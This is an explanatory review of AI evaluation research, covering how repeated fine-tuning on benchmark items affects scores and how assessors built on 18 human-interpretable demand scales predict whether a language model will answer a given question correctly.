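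Fine-tuning had little effect on unrelated tasks. Models fine-tuned on sums did about as well on MMLU-Pro as before, apart from a slight drop when training used more than 40 repetitions. Models trained on MMLU-Pro improved on hard MedMCQA questions, but only up to 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. The authors think the models had learned to pick an option even when unsure.

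*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on near-duplicates of some benchmark questions also improved results on other questions from the same benchmark. A tester therefore can't obtain a clean score just by removing the leaked questions. The finding is compatible with *Contamination Budget*, where a broad set of examples helped models generalise and the damage came from repeating a few examples many times.

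### Are harder instances harder to fix?

According to the abstract of *Contamination Budget*, more difficult items need more depth. The evidence comes from instances that a model got wrong before fine-tuning. With one repetition, the correlation between difficulty and success after fine-tuning was −0.98 for anagrams and −0.95 for addition, so fixes became much rarer as difficulty rose. The correlation was 0.05 for MMLU-Pro and 0.10 for MedMCQA, which indicates almost no relationship. *Contamination Budget* notes that these two datasets cover only a narrow range of high difficulties and may need a larger budget.

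Even for anagrams, the advantage of easy instances disappeared with enough repetition. The table gives the share of previously failed anagrams that the models solved after fine-tuning:

| Repetitions | Expected instances per difficulty level | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 46% | 8% |
| 10 | 10 | 45% | 25% |
| 20 | 5 | 86% | 20% |
| 40 | 2.5 | 81% | 89% |
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

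Mehrbakhsh and colleagues make a weaker claim in the discussion of their results than in the abstract, calling difficult examples "only slightly harder to fix". The difference between difficulty levels is clear for two of the four datasets, and mainly when each instance appears only a few times.

The results for heavy repetition depend on very few instances. With a budget of 500, repeating each instance 100 times leaves room for about one instance per difficulty level. In the addition data, the success rate at most levels fell from 100% at 80 repetitions to 0% at 100. This drop probably has more to do with which sums were sampled than with the 20 extra repetitions. The correlations are also fragile because each is calculated from at most five points, one per level. For example, the value of −0.71 for addition at 80 repetitions reflects complete success at four levels and complete failure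 at the other.

The difficulty scale also depends on the models under test, because nine of the 11 models used to build it were the ones the researchers fine-tuned. The high accuracy of these models on easy instances before fine-tuning is therefore partly true by definition. The rates in the table are less affected because they cover only instances that a model had failed, and its own failure adds the same 1/11 to the difficulty of each.

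The strong correlations could also come from practice rather than memory. An easy instance is one that most of the 11 models got right, so a model that failed on it may have been close to succeeding. Training on 500 sums or anagrams gives the model practice at the task, which may be enough to correct a near miss. Learning one medical fact rarely helps with another, which could be why the pattern is missing from MedMCQA. Testing this explanation would require comparing, at each difficulty level, how often fine-tuning fixes failed instances that were in the training data with how often it fixes those that were not.

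### Memorisation as a repair

The authors conclude that memorisation is an effective way to cheat on a test but a poor way to secure a safe range of operation, or validity envelope. Someone cheating only needs to raise the average score and can ignore questions the model still gets wrong, whereas a developer securing a validity envelope needs the model to be reliable on practically every instance inside it.

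That takes far more repetition. At the easiest level, accuracy on the chosen instances came close to 100% only after about 60 repetitions. At the hardest level, it took 100 repetitions or accuracy never got that high. A budget of 500 repetitions is therefore enough for about eight of the easiest instances, or at most five of the hardest. This much repetition also makes the model worse at other instances of the same task, which may be in the range the developer is trying to secure.

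Memorisation is more practical for a short, closed list such as the capitals of the world. With about 200 countries and 60 repetitions each, the developer needs roughly 12,000 examples. Addition questions are unlimited in number. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers alone, and 60 repetitions of each sum would require 48.6 million examples.

These repetition counts apply to fine-tuning models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and other models may need more or fewer. The 13- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more from repeated examples than those with 1 to 3 billion, while the Llama 3 models improved less than the others. Accidental contamination usually happens earlier, when a test question appears in the enormous amount of text used for a model's initial training, so the counts don't show how many copies there would inflate a score.

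## Predicting success on each task with assessors and demand scales

Repeating training examples doesn't make a model reliable at a task with unlimited instances, such as addition. People who use the model still need to know which requests it will get right. An assessor estimates this for each request, and building one takes four steps:

1. Run the base system on many instances and record whether it succeeds on each.
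2. Describe each instance by features, such as the number of digits in a sum.
3. Train a second model that takes these features and returns a probability of success.
4. Choose a threshold, and run the base system on a new request only if the predicted probability reaches it.

The instances in the first step should not be in the base system's training data. Otherwise some of the recorded successes come from memorization, and the assessor will overestimate the system's chance of success on new requests.

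Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed introduced the concept of an assessor in 2022. Mehrbakhsh has contributed to this line of research through two papers with many authors, the one on predictable AI and a later one on general scales, but did not write the early assessor studies.

A few well-chosen features can be enough to predict whether an agent will succeed at a task. In the predictable-AI paper, Zhou and colleagues describe a study that predicted which agents would complete which navigation tasks in the Animal-AI Olympics. A predictor that used every available feature had a Brier score of 0.148. One that used only the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and position scored 0.154, while always forecasting the overall success rate scored 0.248.

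### Rejecting requests before running the model

Data wrangling means putting data from forms, spreadsheets and free text into a consistent format. In 2022, Lexin Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and three co-authors tried to predict when four GPT-3 models would do this correctly. Their assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs included features of the request, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the size of the GPT-3 model.

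The largest GPT-3 model had an average accuracy of 68.9%. According to Zhou and colleagues, the assessor's Brier score for this model was 0.125 (lower is better), while a constant forecast of 68.9% would have scored about 0.214. The model's own confidence scored better than the assessor, at 0.096, as did the confidence of each of the three smaller models. But an operator has to run a model to get its confidence, and can consult the assessor before doing so.

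In another study, however, assessors predicted success better than the models' own confidence did, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). Schellaert and colleagues built these assessors for more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests.

The data-wrangling team also tried a reject rule that refused every request with a predicted chance of success below 1%. The rule avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Without the rule, 1,000 requests produce 552 correct answers and 448 failures, a baseline accuracy of 55.2% (not the accuracy of the largest model). The rule refuses about 206 of the requests that would fail and 8 of those that would succeed, which leaves 544 correct answers among 786 accepted requests. Accuracy therefore rises to 69.2%, and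 the operator pays for 214 fewer runs.

The rule doesn't produce any new correct answers, and 242 of the accepted requests still fail. The assessor also underestimated the chance of success on the refused requests. It predicted less than 1% for each, but nearly 4% of them (8 of 214) would have succeeded.

### Rating what a question demands

The number of digits helps to predict success on sums but is useless for a legal question. Assessors can instead learn from the text of each question, but then it is hard to see what their predictions depend on, and they usually do worse on unfamiliar tasks. The general-scales paper (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, preprint 2025; *Nature*, 2026) proposes features that people can understand and that apply to any text question.

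The features come from 18 rubrics, each a guide for rating one demand from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The last two cover atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or online, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it.

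Atypicality is included because a model may answer a familiar question from memory. Volume accounts for questions that are long without being deep. If a model gets 95% of simple sums right, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten sums in a set right only about 60% of the time, even though no single sum is harder. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

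As a rule of thumb, one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, then undergraduate and graduate education.

The 18 ratings together form the question's demand profile. One of the paper's examples, a medical question about a 58-year-old man, rates 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, and 4 for natural sciences. Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality each rate 3, the other demands are lower, and spatial reasoning is 0. Unlike population difficulty, the profile suggests that systems might fail on this question because they lack medical knowledge. The ratings also stay the same when better AI systems appear, because the levels refer to people.

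### Checking the machine's ratings

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. People would need far too long to rate them all, so the researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. For each rating, they gave it one rubric and one question and asked it to reason step by step before choosing a level. This produced 289,944 ratings.

Five people then rated a sample of 900 questions, 50 per rubric, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. The researchers measured agreement with an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random rating would produce. Values above 0.7 usually count as good. The index averaged 0.83 for agreement among the people's first ratings and 0.86 for GPT-4o's agreement with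 their final ratings.

All five human raters were authors of the paper, though Mehrbakhsh was not one of them, so outside raters would make the evidence for human agreement stronger. Some of GPT-4o's ratings were also far off. For a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilization, people rated the demand for applied-science knowledge 0 and GPT-4o rated it 4.

GPT-4o was also one of the systems tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. Its role as rater doesn't seem to explain this, because it was also the easiest to predict for assessors that didn't use its ratings. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek-V3 did the rating instead, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable system, while the average quality of prediction hardly changed. Ratings from a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gave somewhat worse predictions. The method therefore doesn't depend on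 GPT-4o in particular, but it does need a capable rater.

### From test results to abilities

The researchers ran 15 language models on all 16,108 questions. To find a model's ability on one scale, they plotted its accuracy against the demand level, as in a system characteristic curve. A question with a low demand for logic may still be hard because it requires medical knowledge, so they kept a question only if no other demand was higher than the one they were plotting. The medical question, rated 5 for applied sciences and 4 for natural sciences, counts towards the applied sciences curve but not the natural sciences curve.

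They then fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the points. The ability is the area under this curve, which is usually close to the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and an accuracy of 62% on the questions used to fit the curve. Zhou and colleagues note that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower the accuracy to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Mehrbakhsh's 2023 paper separated difficulty from performance in the same way on adversarial benchmarks, but with one scale instead of 18.

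A model's 18 abilities make up its ability profile. In these profiles, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. They also seemed better at social understanding, but only about 300 questions tested this.

Profiles can also explain differences between benchmark scores. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Most reasoning demands were around level 3 in the easy half and level 4 in the hard half. The model's ability was near these levels, so a small rise in demand caused a large drop in accuracy. On another olympiad benchmark, RIMO, models did worse when they had to write proofs than when they had to give a number. The benchmark's creators blamed weak mathematical reasoning,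 but Zhou and colleagues found that writing proofs also demanded much more verbal expression and was graded differently.

The exact ability figures need more caution. The fitted curve assumes that every model fails completely at level 20, and this assumption gets half the total weight. No question rates above 5, so any ability above 5 is an extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues also want the levels to form a ratio scale, on which level 4 is twice level 2. The supplement acknowledges critics' argument that a stretched or compressed version of such a scale can fit the test results just as well. A random forest's accurate predictions can't settle the dispute, because its decision trees use only the order of the levels.

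### Forecasting a single question

One way to forecast success is to compare the two profiles directly. For each scale, the researchers subtract the demand from the ability and convert the difference into a probability with the logistic curve of item response theory, setting discrimination to 1. They then average the 18 probabilities, along with a term for guessing. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every scale and receives the medical question. The probability is 27% for applied-science knowledge, where the demand is one level above the ability, and 50% for natural-science knowledge, where the two are equal. The other 16 scales give between 73% and 98%. Without the guessing term, the geometric mean of all 18 is about 80%.

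That is probably too optimistic. Good spatial reasoning won't help a model that lacks the medical knowledge, but in the average, 16 easily met demands outweigh the one that matters. The formula helps explain why a model may fail and ranks questions fairly well, but its probabilities are poor.

A trained assessor can learn from the records how the demands combine. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each model, with the 18 demands and unguessability as inputs. They compared these forests with two assessors that used the text of the question instead. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to predict success.

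### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The researchers tested the assessors in three ways. In the easiest test, the held-out questions came from the same tasks as the training questions. They then held out whole tasks, and finally whole benchmarks. The table gives AUROC and, in brackets, calibration error, both averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. AUROC is the probability that an assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, so lower is better.

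| Held-out questions | Demand profile | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the demand profile ranks questions as well as the fine-tuned model does and is much better calibrated, which matters for setting the threshold of a reject rule. It ranks questions better than the fine-tuned model on new tasks, and by a wider margin on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings do slightly worse than chance.

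Even so, the demand-based assessor gets worse on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710. For GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the training questions, which come from 20 benchmarks that don't cover every combination of demands and include few questions hard enough for the best models. They expect a broader collection to make predictions on new tasks as good as those on familiar ones, but they haven't tested this.

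The supplement also reports an assessor trained only on GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Its AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on new benchmarks. The full profile is clearly better on familiar tasks, but its lead on new benchmarks is only about 0.05, and the single rating does about as well there as the fine-tuned model. The profile is still better calibrated and, unlike the single rating, gives a reason for an expected failure.

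Another problem is the computation needed to use the demand-based assessor. Training it takes four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. But every new request needs its own demand ratings, which the full method obtains with 18 separate prompts to a language model. This could easily take more computation than running the base system and checking its answer, which would remove one of the main advantages of an assessor. Using only the six most informative features, one of which is unguessability, reduces the computation and lowers AUROC on new benchmarks only slightly, to 0.742.

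These comparisons test different assessors on the same base systems, but an operator choosing a product needs to judge the model and its assessor together. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time, but its assessor can't predict which answers will be wrong. Another model is right only 70% of the time, but its assessor can pick out half of the requests, on which the model is right 98% of the time. An operator who needs 95% accuracy can't use the first model but can use the second for half of the requests. For this reason, PredictaBoard, a benchmark that Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores a language model and its assessor together. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it could be used to compare their assessors with others.

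### When the base system changes

An assessor learns where one version of a system fails. If an update raises success on one kind of question from 60% to 80%, the old assessor will still predict 60%, and a reject rule with a 70% threshold will turn away requests that the new version could handle. An update that makes the system worse is more dangerous, because the rule will accept requests that now fail.

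Demand profiles make the assessor easier to replace when a model is updated. The questions keep their ratings, so the developer only has to run the new version on them and retrain the assessor. Zhou and colleagues also offer a shorter set of 6,179 questions, which gave nearly the same ability profiles as the full set. They tried a single assessor for all 15 models as well, with the model's name as an extra input, and it predicted about as well as the separate ones. That doesn't solve the problem of updates, because the assessor can't infer what a new model can do from its name. If a company updates its model without notice, operators may not know that they need to retrain the assessor.

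The 15 models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest, o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so the collection would be too easy for current models. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide questions now at level 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. The selection criteria also excluded tasks with long answers or more than one valid answer, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would predict an AI agent's success on a day-long software project.

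The scales measure what a system can do, not what it tends to do (its propensities). A system might know enough to answer a medical question safely and still give reckless advice. In the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's secondary authors looks forward to extending the method to propensities. An assessor could then forecast whether a system will behave safely on a request as well as whether it will answer correctly.
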